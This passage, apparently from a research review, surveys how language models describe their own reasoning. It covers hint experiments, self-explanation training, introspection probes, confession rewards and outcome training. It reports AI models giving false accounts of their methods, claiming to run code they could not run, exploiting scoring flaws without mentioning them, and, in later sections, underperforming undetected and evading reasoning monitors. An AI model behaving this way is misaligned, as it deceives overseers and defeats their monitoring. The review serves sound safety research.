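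The time horizon probably overstates how long a chain of reasoning Astra can complete without writing it down. A person may take half an hour over a mathematics problem because it involves many calculations, but some of these don't depend on each other, so a network can do them at once. The LessWrong post also points out that someone who knew the relevant facts could answer the questions Astra found hard in under two minutes. Still, the questions about the Danube show that Astra's ability to complete dependent steps without writing them down has grown too.

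A change in design may be part of the reason. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes concern about OpenAI's reported use of a looped transformer, which runs information through some of the same layers more than once before producing a token. A later layer's output can then return to an earlier layer without appearing in the text. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused" but didn't deny that Astra works this way.

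The LessWrong post suggests why looping might help with linked questions. If a network stores facts in its early layers, a model that identifies Belgrade in a late layer can't look up the airport in the same pass. A loop lets the model use the early layers again, and can pass back much more information than a single written token. Looping could therefore help even if it no more than doubles the opaque serial depth. This is only a hypothesis, because outsiders can't examine Astra's network or compare it with a version that has no loop.

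Several safety researchers told Fortune that they were worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show how much further a design could go. Let L be the number of layers, T the number of tokens and D the number of values that represent each token inside the network. Leaving out constant factors, the opaque serial depths of a standard transformer and of a recurrent network, which passes hidden results directly from one token to the next, are:

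transformer: L · (log₂ T + log₂ D)

recurrent network: (L + T) · log₂ D

With 100 layers, 100,000 tokens and 4,096 values per token, the first formula gives about 2,900 and the second about 1.2 million. A recurrent network could in principle carry out a very long calculation in which each step depends on the last, without having to write any of the intermediate results in its text.

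## Models trained to report on their own computations

As models learn to solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, people have to rely more on asking them how they did it. Without special training, models' explanations are unreliable, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's false explanation about carrying a 1 showed. Researchers have tried to train models to describe their methods more accurately, but this requires cases where the researchers already know what an accurate description would contain.

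### Explanations taken from interpretability tools

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used interpretability tools to find out facts about a model, then trained models to state those facts in words. They asked three kinds of question:

- What does this internal feature respond to? If it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names".
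- What happens to the output if someone replaces part of the internal activity? For example, inserting activity from "Rome is the capital of" into "Paris is the capital of" may change the next word from "France" to "Italy".
- What happens to the answer if someone removes part of the prompt? The part removed was a hint, such as "Hint: A", at the end of a multiple-choice question.

For the last two, the researchers simply ran the experiment and recorded what happened. For the features, they used descriptions from Neuronpedia that automated tools had generated. The model received each feature as a list of numbers, in the place where the numbers for an ordinary token would go, and had to translate it into words. If E(q) is the recorded answer to question q, the training loss is:

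L = −average of log p( E(q) | q )

This is the usual loss for predicting text, but the text now comes from measurements of the network instead of from people's explanations.

The researchers also trained a different model on the same facts, to see whether a model explains itself better than another model can. The table gives the share of questions about Qwen3-8B on which the explainer correctly predicted both whether the output would change and what it would be:

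| Explainer | Replacing internal activity | Removing the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B predicted in only 8.6% of cases that the hint made a difference, although the hint did make a difference in about half of them. Training therefore corrected most of an error that resembles the omissions in hint experiments. However, a model can predict what it would have answered without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question again. It would not need to detect how the hint had influenced it, and Qwen3-8B would have an advantage over other models because it would repeat its own mistakes.

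The results for features suggest a similarly modest explanation. A model seems to explain itself well largely because its internal representations match the ones being explained, and a closely related model shares that advantage. In describing the features of Llama-3.1-8B, that model itself scored 76.2 on a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-8B scored 70.3, and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 58.5. But the older Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, slightly higher than Llama-3.1-8B. The score for Llama-3.1-70B rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained a mapping from Llama-3.1-8B's internal states to those of the larger model.

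Self-explanation also needed less data. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen3-8B reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

Training changes the explainer but not the model it explains, so strictly speaking each trained model describes an earlier version of itself. Its descriptions can also repeat the tools' mistakes. Li and colleagues say people should always check such explanations against direct experiments when the stakes are high, and warn that models that understand themselves better may also be better at deception.

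### Reasoning that lets a reader predict the model

A reader who doesn't know about a hint won't ask what would happen without it. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, therefore trained the chain of thought to disclose the hint unasked. They had a second model, the simulator, read a question, the first model's reasoning and its answer, then predict how the first model would answer a changed version of the question:

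score = 1 if the simulator's prediction matches the model's actual answer, otherwise 0

In the hint experiments, the changed version was the same question without the hint. Suppose a model answers A because a professor recommended it, and would otherwise answer B. If its reasoning mentions this, the simulator can correctly predict B. If the recommendation made no difference, falsely claiming that it did would mislead the simulator. The score therefore penalises the model for leaving out a real influence or inventing one, but not for following the professor.

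When the reasoning failed this test, the model had up to ten attempts to rewrite it to state the hint's influence. Training then made the successful texts more likely and the failed ones less likely. Rewriting was five times as efficient as using reinforcement learning alone to find good texts.

Hase and Potts measured how well a monitor could detect the influence of hints using the geometric mean of two rates:

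G = √( share of influenced answers detected × share of uninfluenced answers cleared )

A monitor that detects 80% of influenced answers and wrongly flags 10% of the others scores √(0.8 × 0.9) = 0.85, while one that never flags anything scores 0. Training raised this score by about 35 percentage points. Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before training, but they improved more.

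The simulator's accuracy rose by only 2 points when the changed questions were more varied, for example when they asked for the least of something instead of the most. Training on hints in favor of an option also didn't carry over to hints against one. The models seem to have learned mainly to disclose a particular kind of influence.

Even perfect predictions would not show that the account was faithful, because different methods can give the same answers. When Haiku adds correctly, the explanation about carrying predicts its answer as well as a true explanation would. The simulator could distinguish the methods only on sums where they lead to different mistakes.

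Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe training of this kind as a way to make a model consistent with itself. They add a term to the usual training objective, where φ is higher when a model's description agrees with its behaviour and λ sets how much this matters:

maximise: usual objective + λ · average of φ

Researchers can make a model's description of its method match its behaviour by changing either one. For example, they could train Haiku to say that it adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, or train it to add by carrying, the method it already describes.

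### Preferences that no training text stated

Researchers can also create a fact about a model themselves and then ask the model about it. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned models to make choices according to randomly generated preferences. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same method and give the example of a character called Gregor Samsa who is choosing a washing machine. Each machine has five attributes, such as noise and price, and the character prefers the one with the higher value of U:

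U = Σ pᵢ · (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the value of an attribute, minᵢ and maxᵢ are the ends of its range, and pᵢ is the random weight that the character gives it. Suppose the weights are −2 for noise and −1 for price, and the other attributes are equal. A machine 25% of the way up the noise range and 80% of the way up the price range scores −1.3. A machine at 75% for noise and 20% for price scores −1.7, so Samsa chooses the quieter, more expensive machine.

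The training data contains many such choices but never the weights. The model can't guess the weights from common sense either, because they are random. The researchers ask for them in a separate conversation, so the model can't work them out from its earlier answers.

Plunkett and colleagues found that models could report these weights accurately. Further training on correct reports made the models more accurate. It also somewhat improved their reports about other complex decisions, including ones they had not learned through fine-tuning.

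Atkinson and colleagues then asked when this ability appears, in models that never receive training on reports. They estimated the weights a model was actually using from its choices, and calculated two correlations. Decision performance compares those weights with the intended ones, and faithfulness compares them with the weights the model reports. In a version of Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the two developed at very different times:

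| Training checkpoint | Decision performance | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At checkpoint 1,000, the model made good choices but reported on them poorly, and testing only its choices would have given no reason to suspect the problem. In a comparison of models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, all eventually made good choices, but only the largest began to regain its reporting accuracy. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended with negative faithfulness, meaning their reports tended to run opposite to their choices.

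The researchers think the delay is explained by where the network stores the preferences. When they removed the fine-tuned changes layer by layer, the accurate reporter responded five or six layers earlier than the inaccurate one. A preference stored in a late layer can still guide a choice, but the layers that could put it into words may already have run. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers of a 14-billion-parameter model, which forced it to store the preferences early. Its reports were much better than when they trained all the layers. However, a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to report accurately without the delay.

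### Stored knowledge or access to the computation

A correct report of the weights doesn't show how the model produced it. The model may have drawn on the computation behind a particular answer, or it may have recited facts about itself that it stored during training. Similarly, a driver who says she takes the ring road to work may remember this morning's journey or may only know her usual route. If she took a different road today, only the memory will give the right answer.

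Researchers use the term privileged access for information a model gets from its own internal states and that nobody could get from the input alone. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) note that Plunkett and colleagues guarded well against guessing from the input but accepted that the reports might reflect stored self-knowledge. Stored self-knowledge may be all a user needs when the report is about a stable preference, but it is not enough when a model that usually solves a type of problem has just copied the answer from a hint.

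Atkinson and colleagues looked for evidence that a model's reports and choices have the same cause inside the network. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on one character's preferences, so that both models chose well but only one reported accurately. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. Their average similarity was 0.34 in the accurate reporters and 0.08 in the inaccurate ones. Both tasks relied most on layer 38 in the accurate reporters, while choosing relied most on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones.

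This method doesn't require anyone to read or understand the report. But the researchers built every accurate reporter on the later checkpoint and every inaccurate one on the earlier checkpoint, so the measure might partly detect how long the underlying model had trained. It also compares group averages, whereas a user would need to assess a single model. And even if the report and the choice share a cause, that would show only that both draw on the same preference, which is stored in the weights.

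### Asking models about implanted concepts

To test for access to a passing state, experimenters can change the state and see whether the report changes. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey does this with Anthropic's Claude models. He proposes four criteria for an introspective report:

- It is accurate.
- It is grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different.
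- The influence of the state on the report is internal. A model that infers its state by reading its own earlier text doesn't qualify.
- The model registers the fact about its state before reporting it. If researchers activate the concept of love and the model completes "I am thinking about" with "love", it may only have had an impulse to say the word.

He told the models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they detected one. To represent a concept such as dust, he recorded the network's activity after the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added the result to the network's activity while the model answered. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before writing the word for the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

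Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time with the best layer and strength, and none of the released models reported a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections didn't make the model more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward yes doesn't explain its successes. But after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections made some responses incoherent. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested introspection.

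Lindsey stresses that the models still usually fail, and that they may have invented other details, such as how an injected thought felt. He also has only indirect evidence for the last criterion.

Another of his experiments tested something closer to after-the-fact explanation. He inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's answer and asked about it in the next turn. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its later account therefore depended partly on earlier internal states, which remain available to a transformer as it generates new text. The experiment also shows that such an account can be wrong, since the model had never chosen the word.

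Singh and colleagues argue that a model can detect an injection without representing its own state. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a number exceeds a threshold, and that would not count as self-monitoring. In Lindsey's trials, the statements "someone changed my activity" and "something is unusual" are always true together. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

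Claude's internals are not public, so the researchers tested open models instead. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern, but frequently classified the prompts about obsession as injections. When the models could also answer that the text had influenced them, they still didn't reliably distinguish that influence from an injection. Their reports are consistent with a general sensitivity to anything odd. The researchers add that this doesn't prove the models lack introspection, and that training could probably teach them the distinction.

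In other studies that claimed to find introspection, models predicted labels that researchers had calculated from the models' internal states. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers could predict these labels about as well from the input words, so the models may not have needed privileged access to their own internal states. In one case with three possible labels, Llama-3-70B had been right 46% of the time, and a classifier that saw only two names from the prompt was right 50% of the time.

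A later study, *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), made the injection task more specific. The researchers listed ten words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which word it was, if any. The model had to answer in its first token, so it could not infer the answer from text it had already written. On trials with an injection, three open models averaged 44%, 54% and 66% correct, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. The models did worse than chance when the researchers injected random patterns of the same strength, so the size of the disturbance can't explain the result. But these averages cover only the concepts that had worked best in earlier trials, and the model that averaged 44% was wrong on 37% of trials without an injection.

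Zou and colleagues also found that small groups of attention heads in the middle layers affected whether the model reported an injection, and that one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. When the researchers redirected those later heads to another word, the model tended to name that word's position. They argue that anomaly detection can count as introspection, because a report of an anomaly inside the network can meet Lindsey's criteria.

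Part of this disagreement is about what "introspection" should mean. Under either definition, the injection experiments offer limited help in explaining how a model solved a problem. They show that some internal changes can affect a report without passing through the text, but the models had to identify a concept or a position that someone had tampered with, not describe the steps of a calculation.

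### Which internal states can become words

Anthropic's researchers have since tried to identify the internal states that a model can report. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an internal state would affect the words the model writes, now or later. Let h(ℓ, t) be the network's state at layer ℓ and token t. They calculate:

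J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over t′ ≥ t and 1,000 prompts

For a given state, J ranks the words that the state tends to make the model output. Averaging over many prompts matters because a state may lead to a certain word in one context without being something the model could put into words in general. The J-space is the part of the activity that a few such words can describe.

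Only a small part of a concept's representation lies in the J-space, but that part has most of the effect on what the model reports. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 thought of an item in a category, such as a sport, and named it. The J-space part accounted for 6% to 7% of the variance in the concept's representation. Swapping this part for another item's brought the other item into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%.

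Models also use the J-space for reasoning they don't write down. When someone asks a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the J-space. Replacing it with "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6.

Some skills use the same kind of information without depending on the J-space. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

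Breaking lines at the right width is an even clearer case. A model has to track how many characters it has written, but no numbers appeared in the J-space while it did so. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear and the model answered 46. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but had no effect on where the model broke lines. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the work, compares the line breaking to the brain's control of posture and breathing, which we normally don't notice.

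This suggests why a model might fail to report an automatic skill: the information that guides the skill may never enter the part of the network's activity that reports depend on. The explanation is only partial, because a direct question could bring the line length into the J-space. Even then, the model reported a fact about text it could still read, not how it had been breaking lines.

The evidence on mental arithmetic is mixed. While Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate values 21 and 42 appeared in the J-space in the right order, so a model may be able to report some intermediate results. But the computation that produced 21 from 4 and 17 may still have happened outside the J-space. In other tests, swapping small numbers in the J-space often failed to change the answer. The model may calculate with them elsewhere, or the method may represent them badly. The method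 finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and "a sum of roughly 92" does not. Nobody has shown that this is why Haiku described carrying.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that training what a model reports can change its behaviour. They trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even without interruptions, and removing the implanted concepts from the J-space largely reversed the improvement. Training a model to explain its calculations might likewise change how it calculates, so researchers would have to examine the network again after the training.

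### Rewarding confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that needs no access to the network's internals. After answering, the model is asked for a confession, a separate report that lists every instruction the answer should have followed, judges whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A judge model rewards the confession only for honesty, and this doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can get a higher reward by admitting it.

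In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model marked each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", but the third sentence, marked 12, has 20 words in the published version. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess 4.4% of the time. If this is a share of all responses, the model must have failed to confess a larger share of its violations. For example, if it broke instructions in 20% of its responses, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations. OpenAI says most failures to confess came from confusion, as when the model hadn't noticed its mistake.

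The judge doesn't need to know whether the model broke a rule. OpenAI assumes that a model can usually give a true account backed by evidence more easily than it can invent a false one that convinces the judge. In an experiment that supports this assumption, OpenAI used weak judges that the model could fool to grade both its answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge of its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted nearly all of its violations.

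OpenAI's assumption is reasonable when a model reports whether it broke an instruction, because it can often check by rereading its answer, for example by counting the words in a letter. The assumption is much less reliable when the model reports how it solved a problem. In mental arithmetic, the false explanation that it carried digits is easy to produce and sounds right to a judge, while the model may have no access to the true explanation. Rewarding honesty can make a model more likely to report information it already has, but doesn't give it access to any more.

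A judge that can't check how a model reached its answer can also reward false reports, because it favours whichever report it finds more believable. Suppose a model derives 80 of 100 answers and guesses the other 20, with nothing in the text to distinguish them. If the judge is given these proportions and scores each report by how likely it is to be true, "I derived it" scores 0.8 and "I guessed" scores 0.2. A model that always reports a derivation then averages 0.8, while one that always reports accurately averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The judge could give extra credit for admitting a guess, since models rarely have a reason to do so falsely, but this would reward false admissions too.

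Grading a model's account of how it solved a problem requires evidence from outside the account. Experimenters have that evidence when they planted a hint, chose the model's preference weights or changed the network's activity themselves. They can check a claim to have run code against a log. They have only incomplete interpretability tools for checking most of what a model does in a forward pass.

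Researchers hope that models trained to report accurately in cases where the truth is known will also do so in cases where it isn't. The evidence so far is mixed. Plunkett and colleagues found some transfer to other decisions, but the training by Hase and Potts didn't transfer even from hints for an option to hints against one. A harder test would be to train a model to report hints and preferences accurately, without including arithmetic in the training, and then ask it how it added two numbers. Researchers could compare its answer with an attribution graph that wasn't used in the training.

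## What the cases share, and how much is due to outcome training

Researchers can judge a model's account only if they have other evidence of how the model solved the problem. The table shows what they knew in each case. The accounts in the last two rows matched that evidence more closely.

| Case | Kind of account | Failure | Answer | How researchers knew | Outcome training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
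| 36 + 59 | After-the-fact explanation | Substitution | Right | Attribution graph, tested by intervention | Unclear; not a reasoning model |
| Hints | Chain of thought | Omission | Mostly wrong, right in some tests | Same question with and without the hint | Yes, in the reasoning models |
| Cosine with a suggested answer | Chain of thought | Substitution | Wrong | Attribution graph, tested by intervention | Unclear; same model as for 36 + 59 |
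| o3's code runs | Answers and later explanations | Fabrication | Wrong in the clearest cases | The model had no tool for running code | Yes |
| Putnam proofs | Chain of thought | Omission or fabrication, if not an honest mistake | Right | Real method unknown; graders found unproved steps | Three of the six models |
| Mazes | Chain of thought | Fabrication, with swapped records | Often right | Real method unknown; a program checked the search | Some models, as a later stage |
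| Clues that need working out | Chain of thought | Use of the clue almost always visible | Right | The question was too hard without the clue | Yes |
| Reports of trained preferences | After-the-fact explanation | Few, in the models that reported well | No right answer, only a preferred one | Experimenters chose the preferences | Not as part of the experiment |

Only the attribution graphs depict the method a model used, and they cover a single model. The hint experiments identify one cause of an answer, and the tests without tools show only what the model cannot have done.

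Omission, substitution and fabrication all occur in models that, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell, have had no outcome training. In 2023, before reasoning models existed, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 left hints out of their explanations. Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in school instead of its own, and claimed to have used a calculator it did not have. The maze networks, which learned only from examples, wrote out searches of the wrong maze. These failures therefore do not require outcome training, although it could make them more or less common.

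Barez and colleagues instead group the 36 + 59 example with the Putnam shortcuts and describe the accounts in both as "lossy, not false", so a reader can still use them after checking. That description fits a proof that skips a step, but not Haiku's explanation, which includes the false statement that it carried a 1.

### Four possible causes

**Imitation of human explanations** best explains the misdescribed sum. People describe carrying when they explain addition, and training a network to predict their text doesn't check whether that description matches the network's own method. The same habit may have produced Haiku's claim to have used a calculator and o3's claim to have used a laptop. The maze networks had never seen human language but still copied irrelevant searches from their training examples, which suggests that the imitated text need not come from people. Imitation cannot fully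 explain the hint results. DeepSeek built R1 and its ordinary model, V3, on the same base network, trained on human text, but R1 mentions hints far more often.

**Unfaithful accounts can survive training because the reward ignores them**, as the gradient argument shows. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that when real and simulated derivations both lead to right answers, training will favour whichever is more reliable or needs less computation. But a reward for the answer alone doesn't penalize computation, so training would favour the derivation that needs less of it only if developers also limited the length of the reasoning.

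*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) conjectures that such rewards teach models to guess an answer and then verify it. Giving up earns nothing, while a guess that is right with probability g earns g on average, so guessing is always better. Developers could discourage guessing by deducting k points for a wrong answer. The average reward for a guess would then be

g − (1 − g) · k

and giving up would be better whenever g was below k/(1 + k), which is one half if k is 1. Even so, a model that did guess would lose nothing by presenting the guess as a derivation. The paper offers its conjecture "without claiming causality" and leaves a controlled training experiment for later work.

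The mazes give the most direct evidence that outcome training is a cause, because it reinforced valid searches in one model and invalid ones in others. Outcome training explains o3's claims less well, because it accounts for the guesses but not the invented programs.

**Lack of access to the computation** applies to Haiku, whose intermediate results never appeared in any text, and to o3 in later turns, when its earlier reasoning was gone. It doesn't apply to the cases with hints, because the hints remain in the prompt, where the model can read them.

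OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes an experiment that helps to show whether a model lacks information about how it reached an answer or has that information and doesn't report it. After a model had answered, OpenAI kept the original reasoning in the conversation and asked follow-up questions, such as whether the model had used the hint in a meaningful way. The model wrote new reasoning and then a reply. A monitor that saw the new reasoning got better at working out what the model had done, and it improved more than a monitor that saw only the reply. OpenAI calls the results preliminary, but they suggest that the models had information that they left out of their replies.

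**Rewarding models for how their visible text looks** could explain that gap. Developers often train models with a reward model, a program that scores responses, usually by predicting which ones people would prefer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* describes evidence that reward models give high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations, because they receive only the text. This would also fit Young's finding that models mention hints much more often in their reasoning than in their answers. This explanation doesn't apply to the mazes, where nobody scored the searches for how they looked.

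Rewarding or penalising the reasoning text can also make it less candid. OpenAI's stated practice is to hide the reasoning from graders, the models that score responses during training, so that the chain of thought remains what OpenAI calls a private space where the model isn't punished for what it thinks. But OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the reasoning in some training of recent models. OpenAI's analysis included evidence that this had not made the models harder to monitor, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with the analysis.

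### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

James Chua and Owain Evans compared reasoning models with ordinary ones in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* and found that the three reasoning models described hints much more reliably than all the ordinary models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This is evidence against the idea that outcome training mainly teaches models to leave out their methods, because such training should make reasoning models acknowledge hints less often. The study tested seven kinds of hint, including misleading worked examples and suggestive questions from the user. When a professor's opinion changed the answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's ordinary model.

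The Putnam results are similar, with the reasoning model taking fewer undeclared shortcuts in every pair. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey that covers both studies, concludes that reasoning models are more faithful than the ordinary models they were built from but still far from perfect.

These comparisons don't isolate outcome training. R1 also learned from examples and from rewards for safety and consistent language. The two DeepSeek models differ, too, in where they write their reasoning. An ordinary model reasons step by step in its reply to the user, so the training that shaped its replies also shaped its reasoning. R1 writes its reasoning in a separate text before it replies.

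A fairer comparison would be between the ordinary model's reply and R1's final answer. Much of R1's advantage may come from having a separate place to reason, given the gap Young found between reasoning text and final answers. This probably doesn't explain all of the advantage, because R1 also mentioned hints in most of its final answers, although that result comes from a keyword search and from different hints.

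Chua and Evans suggest another explanation for the difference. In a further experiment, they found evidence that training with reward models makes responses less faithful. Ordinary models may therefore do badly because developers trained their replies this way, and reasoning models may do better because outcome training doesn't judge the reasoning. This would mean that outcome training does less harm than training with reward models, but not that it makes models honest. Chua and Evans also note that their tasks were artificial and that describing a hint's influence is only one aspect of faithfulness.

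### What changed during training

A better test measures the same model at several points during outcome training, as Anthropic did in its 2025 study of hints. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* reports that faithfulness in that study rose at first and then levelled off well short of complete acknowledgement. Young calls the gains modest. Both describe the same experiment, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

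OpenAI saw a similar pattern with a broader measure. It followed two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and tested monitorability, meaning how well a monitor could infer what the model had done. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. OpenAI warns that it studied only two runs and that much larger ones might have a different effect. On some tasks that the models could solve with less reasoning, the chain of thought became shorter during training and the monitor did worse, but this decline was not visible in the average.

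Both patterns would make sense if outcome training first teaches a model to use its written reasoning, then provides no further incentive to make that reasoning a more accurate report. A model that learns to write down intermediate results reveals more of its method as a side effect, but repeating a hint does not increase its reward. This explanation is plausible, but neither company has tested it.

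Liu and colleagues provide a small direct test with a simpler relative of outcome training. They had Qwen3-4B write solutions to mathematics problems, kept the solutions with right answers, and trained the model on them. They then compared the share of undisclosed dependence in its solutions before and after:

| Version of the model | MATH: unfaithful share | MATH: accuracy | Omni-MATH-2: unfaithful share | Omni-MATH-2: accuracy |
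|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.3% | 75.7% | 22.1% | 34.3% |
| Trained on right answers | 19.8% | 78.2% | 22.1% | 35.9% |
| Trained for faithfulness and efficiency too | 18.3% | 78.8% | 20.9% | 35.9% |

Accuracy improved on both sets of problems, while unfaithfulness rose by 2.5 percentage points on one and stayed the same on the other. The rise is almost three times its standard error, if the two measurements are independent.

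For the last row, Liu and colleagues first removed steps that don't lead to the answer. They then trained the model to make each remaining step probable in two ways, where α sets the balance between them:

(1 − α) · log p(step, given all earlier steps) + α · log p(step, given only the steps that justify it)

The second term rewards the model for relying on the steps a reader would expect it to. This reduced the unfaithful share on both sets without lowering accuracy, but on MATH the share remained above its starting level.

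The standard error in such a study covers variation between problems, not between training runs. *Why2Speak* found that three runs with the same accuracy reward but different random seeds differed from one another more than runs with different rewards did. Liu and colleagues' increase comes from one round of training, so it might not recur in another.

*Why2Speak* also tried adding a reward for faithfulness, which did no better than the accuracy reward or the model before training. The reward measured how much the model's decision changed when experimenters disturbed its reasoning. A model could raise that score by depending more on the presence of reasoning text without depending more on its content. A faithfulness reward can therefore be as easy to game as a reward for right answers.

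### Scoring flaws that models exploit without mentioning them

In its study, Anthropic also trained models in settings where exploiting a flaw in the scoring earned a reward. According to Young, the models learned to exploit the flaw more often but mentioned doing so in under 2% of cases.

This result supports the conclusion that reporting didn't increase along with exploitation. Young thinks it also suggests that outcome training "actively decouples" behaviour from stated reasoning, but showing that training reduced reporting would require evidence that the models reported such exploitation more often before training.

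Unreported exploitation can still become much more common when the reporting rate stays the same. Suppose a model exploits a flaw in 5% of its responses before training and 95% afterwards, and both before and after training it mentions the exploit in 2% of the responses that use it. Unreported exploitation then rises from 4.9% of all responses to 93.1%, but someone reading the reasoning would see little sign of the change.

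This seems to conflict with the rise in acknowledgement during ordinary outcome training, but the tasks differ. Writing out its work helps a model solve a hard problem, but there is little to work out when a flaw gives away the rewarded answer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* notes that models often reveal their intentions when cheating takes several steps and a lot of exploration. METR got the same result with clues that its models had to work out in writing.

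### Less evidence in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI had each model perform tasks, then asked a monitor whether a hint had changed the model's answer, which steps the model had taken, or whether it had cheated. The monitor saw only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score was the share of real cases it detected multiplied by the share of other cases it cleared, so guessing by coin toss would average 0.25.

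The monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol for most lengths of reasoning when it could read only the reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which often omitted the evidence and were sometimes empty or nearly empty. The gap mostly closed when both models wrote longer chains of thought.

The gap didn't close in two tests. In one, a patient's opinion included in health questions changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning left out that influence and gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". The earlier hint experiments showed the same kind of omission.

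Astra's final answers cited the hint more often than Sol's did on the health questions and on another test, which OpenAI counts as a clear improvement in faithfulness. This is the reverse of the pattern Young found in open models, and a single score for each model would hide it. Overall, though, the monitor also did worse on Astra when it had access to everything.

OpenAI also measured how well models follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. In one test, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models not to think about the question in their reasoning. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk and didn't show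 how it found the answer.

Earlier evidence had suggested that outcome training reduces this kind of control. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which control fell by more than a factor of ten during such training. In Astra, however, control increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI says it is still looking for the cause. It is fairly confident that there was no significant direct grading of the reasoning, and quite confident that changes to the architecture don't explain the increase. It did find that control rose along with the model's ability to solve tasks without written reasoning.

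That denial covers only Astra's control over its text. The looped design reported by Fortune (2026) may still have helped Astra solve more within a forward pass, and so write less. Astra also differs from Sol in its training data and other respects, so comparing the two cannot show how much of the drop in monitorability is due to outcome training.

OpenAI's most worrying results come from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected, but OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. Without such instructions, Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions.

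The next version continued the trend in some respects. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's finding that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning. Both 6.2 models were also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. The review quotes no finding on whether outcome training was responsible.

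### Right answers and faithful reasoning

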